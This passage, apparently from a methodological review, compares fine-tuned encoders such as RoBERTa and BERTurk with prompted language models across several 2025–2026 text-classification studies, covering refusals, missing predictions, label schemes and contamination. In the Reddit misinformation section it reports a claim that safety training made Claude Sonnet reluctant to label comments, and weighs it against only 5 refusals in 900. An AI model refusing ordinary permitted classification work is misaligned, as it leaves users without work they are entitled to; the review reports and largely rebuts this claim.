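Denney and DiGiuseppe also asked the models which of 322 BBC news articles were about conflict; human coders had marked 53. ConfliBERT, fine-tuned for the task, had an F1 of 0.68 on the conflict class, and a prompted Llama 3.1 from 2024 had 0.32. Among newer models, Jev scored 0.32, Qwen3.8-27B 0.18 and GPT-6 Luna 0.14. Qwen flagged only 15 articles, 6 of which the coders had marked. Since scores did not improve after two years of progress, the most likely explanation is that the coders had a broader idea of "conflict" than the word suggests.

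### Reactions to misinformation on Reddit

Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, classified 900 Reddit comments by whether they expressed belief in a false or misleading claim, corrected it, or did neither. The comments were about three such claims, for instance that one billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California. They split the comments into five parts and fine-tuned RoBERTa five times, each time using 720 comments (15% of them only to choose a checkpoint) and testing it on the other 180.

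They ran the commercial models in April 2026 with one prompt template and two sets of labels. The generic set was "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary". The topic set had six short labels per claim, such as "outrage" and "endorse", which a program mapped back to the three classes.

| Model | Macro-F1, generic labels | Macro-F1, topic labels | Belief F1, generic labels | Belief F1, topic labels |
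|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.62 | – | 0.52 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

The topic-label columns are averages over the three claims. The main comparison is between RoBERTa's 0.62 and Haiku's 0.50, the best commercial result with generic labels. With topic labels, Sonnet moves from last to first among the commercial models and trails RoBERTa by only 0.05. All three commercial models also do at least as well as RoBERTa at detecting belief when given topic labels, although the researchers conclude that fine-tuning helps most with that class.

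They attribute Sonnet's poor result with generic labels to safety training that makes it reluctant to label a comment as spreading misinformation. But Sonnet refused on only 5 of the 900 comments, so refusals had almost no effect on the score. It may instead have applied the label literally. The annotators' "belief" class included expressions of outrage and, for a claim about Donald Trump and bleach, ridicule and political humour. Few people would call a joke about bleach "spreading misinformation". The prompt also didn't specify which claim the comments were about, while RoBERTa could learn that from hundreds of labelled comments.

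The researchers derived the topic labels by reading the annotated comments, so some of those comments belong in the prompted models' label budget.

RoBERTa was trained and tested on comments about the same three claims, an advantage it would lose in practice because someone monitoring misinformation has to deal with new claims every week. The result supports fine-tuning for a claim that already has a few hundred labelled comments, but it doesn't show which system would do better on a new claim.

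### Turkish reviews with a neutral class

In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) sorted Turkish product reviews into negative, neutral and positive. After training on 5,093 reviews, BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT, classified 83.7% of 1,274 test reviews correctly. Logistic regression on word counts reached 79.6%. The best prompted model that answered every question was Qwen3 32B, from 2025, with 77.3%. All six prompted models were open, had at most 32 billion weights, and used the same prompt.

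The paper reports 79.0% for GPT-OSS 20B, but that figure leaves out 148 reviews the model never labeled. Counting those as errors, as a company using the model would have to, lowers the score to 69.9%, below every other model.

Most of BERTurk's lead comes from the neutral reviews. It recognised 61% of them, compared with 31% for Qwen and 16% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers left out the neutral reviews, Qwen scored 90.8% and BERTurk 90.4%. These scores may not reflect how well each model tells positive from negative, because the models could still answer "neutral", which was marked wrong. BERTurk did so on about 90 of the 986 remaining reviews. When it chose positive or negative, it was right 99.3% of the time, so it would probably have scored higher if "neutral" had not been an option.

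In one review that the annotators labeled neutral, the reviewer advises buying a larger size because the item is tight, and describes the quality as average. Another reader might well call that mildly negative. BERTurk had over a thousand neutral examples to learn what these annotators counted as neutral. The researchers also removed common function words before splitting the data, which may have made neutral reviews harder for a prompted model to recognize, because a word like "but" can be important in a mixed review.

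Karakaş and Şimşek limit their conclusion to the models and prompt they tested, and the data support it. Their study doesn't answer the question in its title, because that would take a stronger prompted model and a prompt that explains "neutral".

### A prompted model from 2023

*Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) compared RoBERTa with GPT-3.5 at sorting Walmart survey responses into 16 topics. RoBERTa had 21,000 examples for training and 9,000 for validation, and reached an F1 of 96. GPT-3.5 scored 79 with no examples and 83 with the best of about 15 combinations tried of examples and batch size (responses per request).

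Even the F1 of 83 overstates GPT-3.5's performance, because it leaves out missing predictions. With 50 responses per request, the model returned no prediction for 41.5% of them. Counting those as errors would have lowered its F1 to at most about 74. At the batch size the researchers recommend, only around 4% of predictions were missing, so the correction there is small.

The paper appeared in October 2026, more than three years after GPT-3.5 came out. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* shows how much that gap matters, because it compared old and new models on the same 14 test sets. Among ten systems, GPT-3.5 had an average rank of 8.8, well behind the fine-tuned encoders at 3.2, while GPT-4o averaged 2.4. If GPT-3.5 had been the only prompted model tested, fine-tuning would have won decisively, even though GPT-4o ranked higher on the same data.

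Some of the gap at Walmart might remain with a newer model. The researchers read 100 responses that RoBERTa had classified correctly and GPT-3.5 had not. One response was just "Snack", which belongs under benefits, but GPT-3.5 chose "no complaint". A newer model couldn't reliably guess the right category either without being told. RoBERTa's score of 96 also leaves little room for improvement, so keeping RoBERTa is probably still right for a company that already has the 30,000 labels. For a company without them, the paper's estimate of $11,000 for annotation against $16 for running GPT-3.5 is of little use until someone repeats the test with a current model, as the researchers suggest.

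### A baseline from another paper

The other difficult case concerns the fine-tuned side. In *Do LLMs Outperform Fine-tuned Transformers in Emotion Classification?*, Meinert and Koufakou (2026) prompted a Llama model on a collection of emotion datasets and compared it with previously published RoBERTa results. Zero-shot Llama consistently did worse than RoBERTa. Demonstrations helped substantially on several datasets and made Llama competitive on some.

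Borrowing a baseline saves work and avoids the risk of training a weak one. But the two scores are comparable only if both teams used the same test items, the same classes and the same way of averaging F1, and small differences in any of these can change the score by several points. The earlier team's tuning effort is also fixed, however much the later team works on its prompts. And without RoBERTa's answer to each test item, nobody can run a paired test. LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning on GLUE, described earlier, has the same weakness.

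Readers can check a result based on borrowed baseline scores against a study that trained its own baselines. Biswas, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained theirs to detect emotions in Arabic, using 10,000 labelled tweets, and these fine-tuned encoders also beat prompted models, including GPT-4o and Gemini. Meinert and Koufakou's result is therefore less likely to be due to the borrowed scores alone, although the two studies differ in language and data.

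Meinert and Koufakou conclude that prompted models do not universally surpass older encoders. One sound counterexample is enough to establish that, but it is weak evidence about current models. Stronger models than the ones they tested were available. In April 2026, Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 13 emotions in *Quantifying the Affective Gap*.

### Two wins for the prompted side

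The South Slavic study, from November 2025, is the broadest of the seven. It compares nine prompted models with an existing fine-tuned encoder for each of three tasks, sentiment, genre and topic, in English and five South Slavic languages. For each task, all the prompted models got the same prompt, which included short descriptions of the labels. GPT-5 had the best average rank, 2.3, just ahead of GPT-4o.

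The researchers conclude that zero-shot prompting performs comparably to fine-tuning. That is fair, but the lead in average rank is weaker than it looks:

- Most of it comes from the three English test sets. On the 11 South Slavic ones, GPT-4o averages 2.5, GPT-5 2.6 and the encoders 2.8.
- There are nine prompted models and only one encoder per task, so the best prompted model has more chances to come first by luck.
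- Three of the test sets have only 80 texts, but count as much as one with 2,600.

The topic tasks, which supply 6 of the 14 test sets, have a more serious problem, because their encoders learned from labels that a language model had produced. For topics in parliamentary speeches, that model was GPT-4o, prompted without examples. Comparing the encoder with GPT-4o on this task therefore can't show what human labels would have added. The results are still useful for comparing speed, because the encoder came close to the best score while taking 0.02 seconds per text, compared with 5.5 seconds for GPT-5.

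Contamination is a concern here because the prompted models won. The researchers kept most of the test sets off the public web, a better precaution than most such studies take. The sentiment data was public, however, and the prompted models did best on it. Leaked labels could have helped them there, but probably don't explain the whole result, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 also did well on the private sets.

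The second win comes from Denney and DiGiuseppe's rerun of a study of 945 tweets about two US Supreme Court decisions. They measured the correlation between each model's sentiment scores and the average ratings of three experts. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.82 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.84, compared with 0.66 for a RoBERTa model that other researchers had trained on Twitter sentiment. The prompts contained six labelled examples. Qwen needed them to answer in the right form. Without them, it wrote full sentences for 941 of the 945 tweets.

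Both current models lead by a wide margin, so luck in picking the best one isn't a concern. But the RoBERTa model had no training on tweets about these decisions, much like company A's encoder when it is used on company B's messages. The result therefore supports prompting for a political scientist with six labelled tweets, but doesn't show whether labelling 500 more and training on them would do better. The current models' training data may also include the tweets, since the original study came out in 2025.

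### The checks side by side

In the table, "no threat" means that a failure of the premise would have helped the side that lost.

| Study | All labels counted | Best score not inflated | Equal tuning | Items unseen, practice equal | Test represents use | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meher | Yes, 170,623 | Gap too large to matter | No, class names only | No threat | Yes, later years | Yes, with a similar archive |
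| Lee and colleagues | Not for the topic labels | Yes | No, prompt omits the claim | No threat | No, same three claims | Partly, with a smaller lead |
| Karakaş and Şimşek | Yes, 5,093 | Yes | Roughly, little on either side | No threat | Partly, cleaned text | Yes, for these small models |
| Mathur and colleagues | Yes, 30,000 | Gap too large to matter | Yes, but an outdated model | No threat | Yes, for this survey | Only for GPT-3.5 |
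| Meinert and Koufakou | Depends on earlier work | Depends on earlier work | Different teams | No threat | Varies by dataset | Yes, as a counterexample |
| *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* | Machine-made on 6 of 14 sets | Best of nine models | Roughly | Sentiment data public, practice undisclosed | Partly, some hard texts removed | Yes for "comparable", not for "better" |
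| Denney and DiGiuseppe, court tweets | Yes, 6 in the prompt | Yes | No, encoder trained elsewhere | Unknown | Two court decisions | Yes, for users without labels |

These studies violate the equal-tuning condition more often than any other, sometimes putting the prompted model at a disadvantage and sometimes the encoder.

### Task features and the winning side

Fine-tuned models tend to outperform prompted ones when the labels follow a scheme that the class names don't convey. Examples are the terrorism codes, the BBC coders' idea of conflict, Walmart's survey topics and web genre in the South Slavic study. Prompted models do best when the classes match ordinary concepts, such as whether a speech in parliament is positive or negative.

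Prompted models can do well even when a task has a neutral class or many classes. The parliamentary sentiment data also has a neutral class, and the prompted models did well on it. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) tested language models on a range of political texts. The best one scored above 0.95 on all three reported measures when classifying seven forms of protest, but below 0.5 on all three when classifying eight general topics. A form of protest such as a strike is easy to recognise from its name, while topics overlap.

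Putting definitions in the prompt should help if the model's unfamiliarity with them is the obstacle, but the evidence is mixed. It helped Sonnet a great deal on Reddit, and prompted models matched encoders on three-class Nepali sentiment when they had the annotators' instructions. But the newer models still trailed ConfliBERT when given the codebook. In *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), a study of stigmatising language about stuttering in Turkish, two older models with 7 and 8 billion weights trailed a fine-tuned BERT even with full definitions and decision rules in the prompts. They trailed by more on three classes, which included supportive and neutral uses of the same words, than on two. Small models may be unable to apply rules that a larger one could follow.

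These studies offer little evidence for the expectation that tasks needing outside knowledge or reasoning favour large prompted models. Denney and DiGiuseppe had models place European parties on a left–right scale from their names alone, and Jev's placements had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of experts. But the study didn't include a fine-tuned encoder, and the expert placements were already public when Jev was trained, so it may have been recalling them. In the South Slavic study, GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, had almost the same average rank as GPT-4o, which doesn't.

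The link between unfamiliar definitions and wins by fine-tuned models is plausible but not firmly established. Those studies also gave the fine-tuned models many labels, at least 720 wherever the number is known. On many tasks that is past the break-even point, whatever the definitions. None of the six 2026 comparisons used the most capable prompted model then available. It is also easy to classify a definition as unusual in hindsight, once a model has got it wrong.

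A researcher could avoid that last problem by measuring how unusual the definitions are before running any model. The company could ask a few people outside the customer service team to sort 100 messages using only the five class names, then compare their answers with the official labels. If they put most of the messages about leaking kettles in the wrong class, a model prompted without the definitions will probably do the same.
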